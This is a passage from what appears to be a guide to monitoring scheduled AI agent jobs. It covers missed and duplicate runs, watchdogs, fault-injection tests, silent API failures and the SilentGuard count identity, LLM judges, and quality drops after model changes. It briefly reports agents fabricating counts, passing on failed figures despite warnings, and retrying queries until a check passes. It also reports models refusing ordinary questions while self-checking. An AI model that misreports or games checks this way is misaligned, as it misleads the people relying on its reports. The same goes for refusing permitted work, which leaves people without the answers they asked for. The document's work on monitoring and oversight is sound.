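A scheduled task can keep missing runs after the original cause is fixed. If the GitHub connection of an Anthropic cloud task expires, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and resumes by itself if the owner reconnects in that time. After 72 hours it turns off, and the owner has to both reconnect and turn it back on. A connection that expires on Friday afternoon passes that limit by Monday evening. An owner who only reconnects on Tuesday could easily think the problem is solved, but if the task has a check-in deadline, the alarm will go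 off again on Wednesday morning because the task is still off.

A job can also run twice. Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* describes how outside software, such as an alerting tool, can start a cloud task. Every successful request opens a new session, and there is no idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request. If the session starts but the reply gets lost, the alerting tool will probably try again, and two sessions will work on the same alert. Plane has a similar feature that can start a run from an event in an HR system, and it asks callers to include an idempotency key when they retry.

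A script that runs twice usually posts the same digest twice, which is untidy but harmless. Two model runs may count differently, so the channel could get one digest with fourteen tickets and another with four. The harness therefore has to block the second digest at delivery.

The harness can avoid posting the same report twice by giving each delivery a key made from the job's name and scheduled date, such as "ticket-digest, 7 October", and storing the keys in a small database that accepts each one only once. Before posting, the harness looks for today's key. If the key is already there, the run stops or edits the existing message. The page to the engineer needs its own key, since a run could crash after posting the digest but before sending the page.

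A crash can also happen between posting the message and storing the key. If the harness posts first, the retry will find no key and post a second digest. If it stores the key first, the retry will find the key and stop without posting the digest. For a digest or a page, posting first is better, because a duplicate is only a nuisance. For a job that pays refunds, the harness should store the key first, and an alarm should flag any key that has no matching payment.

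When several agents share a list of work, each needs to claim an item before starting it. Hive's agents do this in a shared database and skip anything another agent has claimed. Anderson considers two agents fixing the same problem at once the most dangerous failure in this kind of system. After three failed attempts at an item, Hive sets it aside and notifies the operator. An earlier version would have tried the same hopeless repair every 15 minutes.

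### Jobs that nobody scheduled

A deadline only helps if the monitor has an entry for the job. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a daily analysis job in the assistant system from the previous section. The job was complete, had passed its tests and was on the system's official list of jobs. It never ran because nobody had done the last step, which was to add a line to the crontab, the file that tells cron what to start. According to Wu's blog post *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (2026), the job missed two runs at 22:30 before the user noticed, 48 hours later.

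Wu identifies three small faults that hid the omission. A script that looked for differences between the official list and the crontab searched for only one of two possible warnings. The helper program that adds lines to the crontab could report success when the system had rejected the line. And a job that doesn't run writes no log, so there was nothing for a log scanner to find. (The second fault is puzzling, because the blog post says that nobody ran the helper for this job at all.)

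Wu's remedy was a program that compares the declared jobs with the scheduled ones at every audit. It reads the names of all enabled jobs from the official list and reports any that are missing from the crontab. For the first week it only sent alerts. Wu reports that in that week it found 36 declared jobs and 36 scheduled ones, with no false alarms.

Wu then let the program add missing lines itself. Wu describes a bug that put a duplicate line into the crontab, causing jobs to run twice. The problem came back three times until Wu stopped the audit from making changes. Wu's rule since then is that an audit never changes anything. That seems right, though a separate program could still make repairs automatically.

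Checking that a job is scheduled doesn't show that it is scheduled for the right times. Wu's *Why Enterprise AI Needs Ontology Before It Needs More Models* describes a digest of new research papers that woke its owner at 4 in the morning on 7 April 2026. The official list scheduled the digest for 08:00 and 20:00, but the crontab still had an old schedule of every three hours. Four layers of checks had passed because they confirmed only that the job was in the crontab. The same investigation found that six chat channels had no address in the settings, so the system had been dropping every notification for them.

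The comparison program that Wu published a month later still matches jobs by name, so on its own it would accept a job with an outdated time and could also accept one that appears twice. A fuller comparison would check each job's time, time zone and number of entries, and look for entries that aren't on the official list.

The monitor's own list has the same weakness. If someone has to add each new job to the monitor by hand, they may well forget to add the same job they forgot to schedule. The monitor should therefore take its deadlines from the official list automatically. A job that someone declared but never scheduled would then miss its first deadline, so Wu would have learned about the analysis job on the first evening.

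### Who watches the monitor?

Wu's system had a watchdog, a script that checked on the other programs, but it stopped working and Wu didn't find out for seven days. The script used awk, a standard text-processing tool, and the Mac's version of awk aborts when it meets certain malformed characters. The script was also set to exit at the first error, which is normally good practice, but here it meant that one malformed character could stop the monitoring for the whole system.

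Wu changed the watchdog so that it sends an alarm about itself when it hits an error and updates a file whenever it runs. An independent job can then check the file's age. The file matters more than the alarm, because a program that has crashed or never started can't be relied on to report its own condition. Wu records another case in which a watchdog's alarm about itself had stopped working, because the old version of the Mac's command shell ignores such alarms inside functions unless the script enables them there.

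The independent job needs to be watched too. Two monitors on different machines can check each other, which avoids adding a third that would itself need watching. Both would have to fail at the same time for the failure to go unnoticed, which is unlikely unless they share something, such as a network connection or an account.

Shared parts are easy to overlook. The gateway in Wu's system, the program that all messages pass through, was once down for nine hours, and three alarms failed to reach anyone. A filter for quiet hours muted two channels, including the one for emergencies. A program that checked whether the gateway was running wrote a warning to a log but notified nobody. A restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway was healthy.

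Wu concludes from this that an alarm must not depend on the thing it watches, so an alert that the gateway is down has to travel by a route the gateway can't block. This is a good rule, but by Wu's own description, none of the three alarms failed because the gateway was down. One alarm had two separate channels, but a single filter muted both. The other two alarms would have been useless on any route. The rule should therefore be broader. An alarm should share as little as possible with what it watches and with other alarms, including filters, logins and settings, and it should reach a person.

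For the ticket job, a warning about a missing digest shouldn't go to the chat channel where the digest belongs, because if the login to the chat service has expired, neither will arrive. A text to the engineer's phone is better, sent from a different machine with a different login. If the phone has quiet hours until 8, someone has to exempt this number, or the 07:20 alarm will arrive 40 minutes late.

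The 13 hours of empty replies described in the previous section are harder to guard against because nothing had stopped. OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* tells owners to leave that file empty, or containing only comments, if they don't want periodic wake-ups. The model's harmless note about a finished task therefore acted as a switch for the wake-ups. A monitor on the gateway, the model or the harness would have shown no fault.

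Wu's repair stops the model's ordinary file tools from writing to files with a special function. If the model tries, a program in between replaces the text with a comment. This blocks only that one route, so a more general check would send the assistant a test question every hour and confirm that an answer reaches the user's end, after the last filter. The harness in the ticket example reads the digest back from the channel after sending it for the same reason.

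### Checks that check nothing

Wu's daily audit program runs hundreds of small checks on the system. It reads the short piece of code for each check from a particular field of a settings file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty piece of code, got no error, and recorded a pass. Wu says this went on for months, but the audit dates from April and the study ended on 11 June, so it can't have lasted much more than two months.

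In another case, the audit's summary counted only failed checks. It left out checks that had crashed, because their status was "error", and reported that everything was in order. In both cases the audit counted the absence of a failure as a pass, just as a team might take an empty channel to mean that nothing is wrong.

Wu found the 67 empty checks through fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose to see whether the check meant to catch it reports the fault. Wu calls this sabotage validation. When Wu broke the thing that a newly written check was supposed to protect, the check still passed. The same method exposed checks that could never fail because they searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

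Every alarm on the ticket job needs a test of this kind:

| What the owner breaks | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Turn off the schedule for one morning | A text arrives at 07:20 |
| Have the harness post an empty digest | No check-in goes out, and a text arrives at 07:20 |
| Revoke the login to the chat service | The text still arrives, by its separate route |
| Start the same run twice | The channel shows one digest, and the engineer gets one page |
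| Stop the monitor | The second monitor sends a warning |

The owner should do this with the real phone and the real channel, since a test copy may not have the quiet-hours filter. It is also worth repeating after any change to the harness or the alarm settings, because even a renamed field can stop a check from working.

Fault-injection tests can only cover faults that somebody has thought of. Wu ran 16 of these tests against the whole system, of which ten repeated known incidents and six probed suspected weak points. The system caught all 16 faults, but only after Wu had added checks for the ones it missed at first, and Wu doesn't say how many it caught originally.

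### What an audit of 15 incidents found

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents. For each, Wu asked whether the audit as it stood beforehand could have caught it, why not if it couldn't, and whether the checks Wu added afterwards would prevent the same kind of failure.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks would have fully prevented it | 0 of 15 |
| Existing checks would have given a partial early warning | 2 of 15 |
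| The audit had no checks of the relevant kind | 12 of 15 |
| New checks at least half block a recurrence | 13 of 15 |

Wu concludes that an audit can stop old failures from coming back but can't predict new ones. The result of zero out of 15 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Wu's collection leaves out failures that a check caught in time, which makes a zero close to guaranteed.

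The 12 cases are more informative, because Wu judged that nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system, so running the existing checks more often or more carefully wouldn't have helped. The count of 13 is also a judgement, made by the people who wrote the new checks, about what those checks would do. Wu reports no recurrences for any lesson that became an automatic scan of the whole codebase, but the study covers only eight weeks.

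New checks can also cause failures. Besides the duplicate crontab lines, Wu describes a helper that was meant to fix one silent failure by retrying a command. The way it returned error codes stopped twenty other scripts halfway through, again without a message. Wu now tries to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one.

A check-in deadline can catch a failure whose cause nobody has seen before, because it checks for a result. Most of Wu's checks look for a particular cause, so they only cover faults that somebody already knows about. A deadline would have caught the unscheduled job on the first evening. With the monitor on another machine, it would also have caught the dead watchdog and the nine-hour outage within one missed deadline. Making the check-in depend on finding the new backup file on the drive would have triggered an alarm after the first failed backup, though Wu would still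 have had to work out why macOS was blocking the backup.

The same deadline would not have caught the "Hugging Face platform crisis" or the weekly review made of leftover headings. Both arrived on schedule and in the usual format, so a harness that checked only for a message with the right date would have sent its check-in on time.

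## Which checks catch a wrong result that looks right?

A digest can arrive on time and still list four urgent tickets when there are fourteen. Catching this error requires checking the number itself. A digest that breaks a fixed rule, for example by counting more urgent tickets than open ones, is certainly wrong, but one flagged as odd by a program trained on normal runs or by a second language model may still be correct.

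| Check | On the ticket digest | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness and completeness | The data is from this morning, and the harness received every open ticket | The model counts the wrong field |
| Format and range | The count is a whole number between zero and the number of open tickets | Four instead of fourteen |
| Reconciliation | The count matches a second source | Both sources use the same broken filter |
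| Invariant | Urgent tickets plus the rest equal all open tickets | The filter also matches a similar label |
| Learned pattern | The run resembles earlier healthy runs | A normal-looking run that reads a wrong value |
| LLM judge | Another model finds nothing wrong with the digest | A believable number that the judge can't test |

### Fresh and complete inputs

Stale data passes most of the other checks. If the harness reads yesterday's copy of the ticket database, the counts will add up and fall in the normal range, but they will be a day old. The harness should compare the copy's timestamp with the current time before it starts the model. The age of the newest ticket is a weaker sign, because many hours can pass without a new ticket on a quiet Sunday.

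Incomplete data is just as hard to spot in the finished text, and sometimes the data source causes it by cutting a list short. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports tests of public research APIs, which programs use to request data from scientific databases. The researchers asked 14 of these APIs for more records per page than the API allowed, and six returned a shorter page with a success code and no error message.

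Many APIs return the total number of matches with each page of results. The harness can compare that total with the number of records it received and stop if any are missing, for example if it has only 50 out of 120.

### Format and range

A format check tests whether a result has a shape that the tool can return. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes one that flagged none of 1,825 healthy agent runs and caught 46% of the runs into which Dubey had injected corrupted content. Of its 218 alarms, 215 came within one step of the fault.

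A check like this would probably have stopped the "platform crisis" in Wu's system, because "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" doesn't look like a point extracted from someone's notes. The check has to run between the two steps, because the second model's analysis was in a normal format again.

Range checks need more care. The number of urgent tickets can't be negative or exceed the number of open ones, so the harness can safely block a digest that breaks either limit. If the range is based on the past month, the harness should add a note to the digest and leave the number in place. For example, if the count has stayed between 5 and 25, a real outage that produces 60 urgent tickets will fall outside the range just when the team most needs the digest.

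### Comparing with a second source

Reconciliation means comparing a result with a figure that reached the harness by another route. Accountants have long used it, and a failure at Public Health England in autumn 2020, which involved no AI, shows what can happen without it.

In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, then Health Secretary Matt Hancock told Parliament that an automated transfer of files from laboratories to Public Health England had failed. Over eight days, the reported daily figures left out 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests. These results also didn't reach the contact tracing system, although every patient got their own result as usual. The agency's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* dates the missing cases to between 25 September and 2 October, with most in the last few days.

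The published figures still looked reasonable. England had around 8,200 reported cases a day in late September, according to *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023). The missing cases averaged about 2,000 a day. A shortfall of that size is hard to see in a number that changes daily, so the figures would probably have passed a range check.

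A row count would have exposed the gap on the first day if the laboratories had reported how many positives they sent each day and the agency had compared that number with the records it loaded. The first count has to come from the laboratories' own records, because the spreadsheets may already have been missing rows. Some accounts describe Excel files that were too large to load, while others describe spreadsheets that lost every row beyond a size limit. In the second case, the number of rows in the spreadsheet would have matched the number in the database even though records were missing.

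The failure delayed contact tracing, which took six days on average for the affected cases and three for others. In an early model, the failure led to up to a third more infections and 30–40% more deaths. Findlater and colleagues, several of whom worked for the agency's successor, later matched the 15,861 records they counted as affected to outcomes. They found no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths, but deaths were too rare for them to detect a small effect. They did find some evidence of extra infections outside the home.

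For the ticket digest, the second source could be the support tool's own dashboard, or a fixed script that reads a nightly export. The harness could also use the previous day's figures. If 112 tickets were open yesterday, and since then customers have opened 31 and the team has closed 23, then 120 should be open today. Tickets keep arriving between the two readings, so the owner must allow a margin of one or two, and errors smaller than that will pass the check.

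The two sources also have to be independent. A second query through the same API with the same filter mistake will return the same wrong number.

### The count identity

Dip and colleagues use the term "silent API failure" for a reply that reports success but doesn't answer the request. To find out how common this is, they sent each of 15 research APIs an unfiltered query, a correctly filtered one, and two or three with a plausible mistake in the filter's name. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 matches when the right answer was 4,225.

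Three APIs also ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. Counting the shortened pages too, 11 of the 15 APIs showed at least one silent fault.

Nothing in the reply to a misnamed filter reveals the problem, but extra queries to the same API can. Dip and colleagues built a system called SilentGuard, in which the harness sends those queries itself and tests the results against invariants. An invariant is a property that any correct result must have. The most important one is the count identity:

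matches with a condition + matches with its negation = matches without the condition

If C is the condition under test, A is all the other conditions, and N is the count the API returns, then N(A and C) + N(A and not C) = N(A).

Suppose 120 tickets are open, 18 urgent and 102 not. The harness queries all three counts, confirms that 18 + 102 = 120, and releases the 18. Now suppose an update has renamed the "urgent" field and the database ignores filters it doesn't recognise. The queries for urgent and non-urgent tickets each return 120. They add up to 240 instead of 120, so the count fails the check.

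The harness repeats the test for each condition in the query, so a query for tickets that are both open and urgent needs four extra queries, two for each condition. The test doesn't need another model call, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

SilentGuard also has simpler checks. If the API publishes a list of its parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses a parameter not on the list. It can also swap a filter's value, such as from "urgent" to "low", and check whether the count changes. An ignored filter gives the same count for both. The swap caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that the real APIs had ignored.

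### What models do with a warning

Dip and colleagues found that detecting a silent fault was only part of the problem. They gave seven open-weight models 36 questions, each asking how many of a catalogue's 400 synthetic records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a count. In some runs it had one of six silent faults, which repeated however often the model asked.

Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, later took the same test. The table shows the share of faulted runs that ended in a wrong count.

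| What the harness does | Seven open models | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warns the model that the count failed | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warns, and allows the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withholds the failed count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

On average, withholding the count took the three OpenAI models from 70.2% wrong to 0.5%.

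The experiment separates evidence, permission and enforcement, which a designer might otherwise treat as one thing. Evidence is a test result showing that the count can't be right. Permission means the prompt lets the model answer without a number. Enforcement means the harness decides what happens to the failed count, whatever the model would do.

Dip and colleagues had a separate model judge each result, with and without the numbers from the extra queries. When the harness blocked everything the judge rejected, 6.1% of answers were wrong if the judge had those numbers, compared with 70.8% if it didn't. When the judge could only advise, 71.2% were wrong, because the agents reported the count anyway in 77.4% of the runs it had flagged.

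The agents took some notice of the warnings. After a warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The grading counts "120 urgent tickets, but this figure failed a check" as wrong, although a team would much rather read that than a bare 120. So the 70.1% somewhat overstates the harm in a digest that people read, but not when code acts on the number, for example by paging the engineer when the count is above ten.

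Permission helped a lot on average, but error rates for individual open models ranged from 0% to 59%. An owner who relies on it depends on how one model behaves, and the provider may replace that model next month. Telling a model to be cautious without giving it any evidence had almost no effect.

Enforcement gave nearly the same result for every model, with at most 4% of answers wrong, and the models did as well as before when nothing was broken. But in a variant that accepted only checked counts and left the failed number in view, up to 24.8% of answers were wrong, depending on the model. About half of those errors came from agents that kept trying other queries until one passed. SilentGuard removes the failed number from the reply and accepts a count only from a query with at least as many conditions as any other in the run.

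When the three OpenAI models ran the check themselves, they gave a wrong count in only 4.5% of faulted runs, but their accuracy on fault-free questions fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they mostly refused to answer.

### What the count identity misses

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by withholding an answer. In 95.8% of the faulted runs, the open models reported that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The digest message would then contain no count, which would set off the 07:20 alarm. This is a good outcome for a recurring job because someone has to fix the query only once, while without the check a renamed field would make every later digest wrong too.

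The check can also fail when the count is right. If five of the 120 tickets have a blank priority field, many databases leave them out of both the urgent and the non-urgent group, and 18 + 97 is only 115. Counting the blank tickets separately fixes this, but SilentGuard doesn't do it. A ticket that arrives between two queries also makes the check fail, which is one reason to repeat a failed check before acting on it. If the database ignores the word "not", the check adds 18 + 18 and fails, even though 18 is correct.

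Some faults leave the identity intact. Suppose the filter for "urgent" also matches seven tickets labeled "urgent-waiting", which the team doesn't count as urgent. The database returns 25 for the condition and 95 for its negation, which still add up to 120. Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types after they had finished the method, including some of this kind. On the six new types, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

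The identity also doesn't show whether the model's query answers the right question. A count of tickets with "URGENT" in the subject line satisfies it, as does a count based on a field that the support team no longer fills in. This was a frequent problem with real APIs. Dip and colleagues examined 60 wrong answers from their tests on such services and found that the identity would have caught 8. In 14 cases, the model had dropped a condition and was left with only one condition. In the other 38, it had written a different but self-consistent query.

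In the larger test on real services, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard cut the open models' rate of wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, but checking against the list of permitted parameters did just as well alone, at 21.0%. That makes the list a good first check for an owner to add. It doesn't help when the name is right but the value is wrong. In a test where the documentation gave dates in the wrong format, every answer was wrong with the parameter list alone. The value swap reduced the error rate to 20.0%, mostly by withholding the count.

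All of these figures come from the people who designed the method. They wrote down their predictions before the planned experiments, but they added the OpenAI models afterwards without predictions, and company policy prevents them from releasing those logs. Five of the six faults in the main experiment are ones that the identity is built to catch, so the 1.7% is an estimate for that kind of fault. The gap between warning a model and withholding the number probably generalizes better, because both used the same kind of evidence and the gap appeared in most of the models, though it was small for Sol.

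### Learning what a normal run looks like

Many outputs have no simple equation to test. Another option is to collect healthy runs, identify what they have in common, and flag any run that differs.

Dip and colleagues tested a published method that learns rules from clean API replies, such as which fields are always present and which values are always positive. The rules did badly on silent faults, firing in 3.5% of the faulted runs and 6.2% of the clean ones. A wrong count of 120 urgent tickets is still a positive whole number in the right field, so it breaks no such rule.

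A learned rule may also hold in the examples only by coincidence. SilentGuard estimates the chance of a false alarm as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples in which the rule held, and it withholds a result only if the estimate is 1% or less. That takes 98 clean examples, and until then the harness only warns. A daily digest would need more than three months to collect them, and a job that runs every half hour would need about two days.

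Dubey's monitors record four things at each step of an agent's run: the text it produced, how uncertain the model was, which tool it called and how long the call took. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step. The monitor measures how far off the prediction was, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. An alarm goes off if the total passes a threshold. Several slightly odd steps in a row can therefore trigger an alarm even if none of them would alone. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds, a tiny fraction of the time a model call takes.

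In tests with injected faults, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of runs in which the agent received the wrong document. An agent with the wrong document still takes normal steps, so a behavioural monitor has little to detect. The network did much better than a far simpler statistical measure only when the run continued for nine or more steps after the fault. The ticket job needs about three tool calls, so it is probably too short for the network to have a large advantage.

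Dubey also collected 30 runs without injecting any faults, at a setting that makes the model's output more random. Eleven failed, including seven in which the agent stopped without producing a result. A five-line rule that tested whether the last step was empty or only a tool call caught all seven and raised no false alarms. Three runs contained fabricated counts, and the behavioural monitors caught one of them.

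Even that one catch means little, because the monitors also flagged 36% of healthy runs at this setting. Dubey planned a larger study of fabrication, but it produced only two candidates, below the minimum of ten set in advance, so Dubey draws no conclusion from it. Dubey concludes that watching an agent's steps can't reveal a wrong but well-formed number, which has to be checked against an outside reference.

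### Recomputing the answer, and repairing it

Two fixed checks did better than the behavioural monitor on the same tasks. One recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it had received, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every tool call the task required. Recomputing the total caught 60% of failures, and the two checks together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The behavioural monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms.

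Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so the fairer test is on 120 later ones, where the two checks caught 93% with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. (Zero in 64 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, which would mean about two false alarms a day for a job that runs every half hour.)

In the ticket job, the harness would count the urgent tickets in the database's reply and compare the result with the number in the digest. If the count is above ten, it would also confirm that the run called the paging tool. Both checks depend on the reply being correct. If the database didn't apply the filter, the harness would recount the same 120 tickets and find no error, so the job needs the count identity too.

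After a check fails, the harness can also try to get a correct answer. Dubey took 55 wrong runs, returned each to the last step where it had gathered facts, and let the model continue. Some failures disappear on a second attempt by luck, so Dubey included a control in which the model only tried again. The control recovered 16% of the runs, compared with 45% when the harness also told the model which check had failed, without giving any values. Over all 120 runs in that set, success rose from 52% to 73%, and the repair made no correct run wrong.

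Dubey also tried a more detailed hint that included the check's finding with its values, but it didn't help further. It recovered 36%, even though 26 of the 55 hints contained the correct total. Only the 45% result remains statistically significant after correcting for Dubey's five comparisons with the control.

These repairs worked because the data was good and the model had made a mistake with it. If the data source is at fault, a retry fetches the same bad data. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that recounted a different way when a count failed. It recovered many correct counts for the faults they had designed it for. On new kinds of fault, it made 49 wrong repairs and marked them all as verified, which in a digest is worse than giving no number.

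For the ticket job, this suggests letting the model try again if its total doesn't match the number of tickets it received, and withholding the total if the second attempt doesn't match either. The harness should run the checks before it posts the digest or pages anyone, so that a retry can't send a second message.

### Language models as judges

Arithmetic can't test a sentence such as "most of today's urgent tickets concern failed logins". A second language model, usually called an LLM judge, could test it if the harness provides both the digest and the tickets.

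Judges have a mixed record. Dubey tested one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a labelled set of agent runs. It detected 54.8% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the healthy runs. It detected all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its task, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content. The behavioural monitor caught all of the corrupted cases in that dataset, so using both catches more failures than using either alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, fairly small model, and a current one may well do better.

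Even a decent judge can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose two digests in 100 are wrong. A judge with the rates Dubey measured would catch one of the two on average and wrongly flag about five of the 98 good ones. The team would get about six warnings, and only one would be real.

A stronger judge won't necessarily solve this, because the limit is often the information it has. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, the judge was almost useless without the extra counts, and any reader who saw only a well-formed reply would have been in the same position. With the counts, it flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs but also 13.9% of the clean ones. A line of code that adds two numbers is cheaper and more accurate, so it is better to use a judge only for checks that code can't do.

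Wu has used a language model as a judge in a working system. A daily job, the "observer", has the model criticise the previous day's messages against a list of quality rules. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but the job also had two bugs. One was a wrong file path, and the other, in how the job sampled text, led the model to report that a message had been cut short when it hadn't. Wu doesn't say how many reports were correct and how many were false, so the case shows that such a judge can be useful but not how reliable it is.

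Wu concludes that a judge is one more language-model component and can fail in all the ways the others can. For example, it can turn a loading error into a confident review. The owner should therefore test it with planted errors, like any other alarm. An observer that reads yesterday's output is also too late to make up for a missed page.

Wu also cites earlier research in which strong judges matched people's preferences between answers more than 80% of the time. Such a judge might have given the "platform crisis" digest a good mark because it read well.

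### After the model changes

A job can pass every check for months and then get worse because the model behind it has changed. The usual protection is a fixed test set of saved inputs with known correct answers. For the ticket job, the owner could save the data from 30 mornings and have a person count the urgent tickets in each. The set should include a morning with no urgent tickets, one with more than ten, one with blank fields, and one with a database error. After any change, the harness runs the job on all 30 in a test channel and compares its counts with the person's. Each case needs several runs because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time.

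Quality can drop even when the provider hasn't announced a new model and the model name stays the same, as happened in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected about 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

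Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic says that only the bugs were to blame and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

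Nothing visible had changed for someone with a scheduled job, and the run record would have listed the same model before and after. A test set might also have missed the problem. With 0.8% of requests affected, a test of 50 requests has only about a one-in-three chance of including an affected request, and that request might still return the right answer.

In a second case, from spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model, not to the model itself. In March, Claude Code's default setting for how long the model reasons went from high to medium, a change Anthropic announced to users. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words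 or fewer.

The third change, an added instruction, had gone through several weeks of internal testing. Only a broader set of tests, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. People who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected, so an owner should rerun the test set after an update to the harness or the prompt, as well as after a new model. Scheduled jobs that open a fresh session each time would probably have avoided the idle-session bug, but not the other two changes.

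A single team's test set is too small to detect a drop of this size. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 87% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,800 test cases per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions run the same cases. Thirty mornings are enough to show that a new model reads the wrong field or stops calling the paging tool. The team has to rely on the provider to find small losses of quality, which can take weeks, as it did in both of these cases.

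Drops in quality are especially easy to miss in unattended jobs. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who argued that people notice a drop when they work with the model directly, but that in an automated pipeline it goes unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream". Reddit users also complained that Claude Code passes work to a smaller model, Haiku, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. These are anecdotes, but they are a reason to record the model that actually handled each step instead of the one named in the settings.

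Learned monitors also need attention after a model change. Dubey calibrated one on runs by Alibaba's Qwen model and applied it to runs by Meta's Llama on the same tasks. It flagged 75% of the healthy runs and was no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones. It worked again after recalibration on Llama's runs. The checks that recalculated totals and looked for required calls needed no adjustment and caught all 110 failures in the Llama runs.

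The harness can also run the job on one saved morning's tickets each day, just before the real run, and hold back the digest if the count is wrong. This extra run catches a serious change in the model, the prompt or the harness on the day it happens, even if the provider hasn't announced it. Because it uses old data, it can't detect that the support team stopped using the "urgent" field last week. The saved tickets still have that field filled in.

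## Do the people who read the reports catch the errors?

The evidence seems to conflict on whether a human reader is a good last check. People reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's system. But in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers missed most of the hidden defects in an AI agent's code.

Both results can be true because they are shares of different totals. Wu counted only failures that somebody eventually found. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which readers find 21, automatic checks find 9, and nobody finds the other 70. Readers then make 70% of the 30 discoveries but catch only 21% of the errors. To measure what share of errors people catch, a researcher has to know how many there were, which usually means planting them.

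### Programmers checking an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted output without examining it closely. One checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Some knowingly cut corners on work that didn't matter much, while others realised only afterwards that they had done so.

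In the experiment, each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote a function for each. In every round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect that the supplied tests didn't catch, and one failed the tests and included a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They knew the tests covered only basic functionality. They also had to get the tests to pass before moving on, so they could hardly overlook a visible failure.

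The participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and one participant reported suspecting a trap and checking more thoroughly as a result.

The rate also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only 8% in the hardest task. The 39% is an average over six defects, and a different six could have given a very different figure.

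Participants' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, the average rating was 4.12 when the defect survived and 4.30 when they had fixed it.

Skill in the underlying task helped. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same is true of reports, the best person to check the ticket digest is someone who handles tickets every day, even if a colleague knows far more about AI.

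### Feeling vigilant, acting vigilant and finding the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "oversight" that are often conflated. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the fault.

Participants went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. They didn't see what the evidence meant in five of these cases, but recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed two more defects by less direct routes, bringing the total to 28.

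The billing task shows that running tests isn't enough to catch an error. A test with a cancelled charge looks careful, but the faulty code passes it. The code fails a test with a charge and an equal refund, because it doesn't return the correct balance of zero.

If a digest lists four urgent tickets when there are fourteen, a reader who opens those four and confirms that they are urgent will probably feel reassured, but this check can't reveal the ten missing tickets. To find an undercount, the reader has to pick urgent tickets from the database and see whether the digest includes them.

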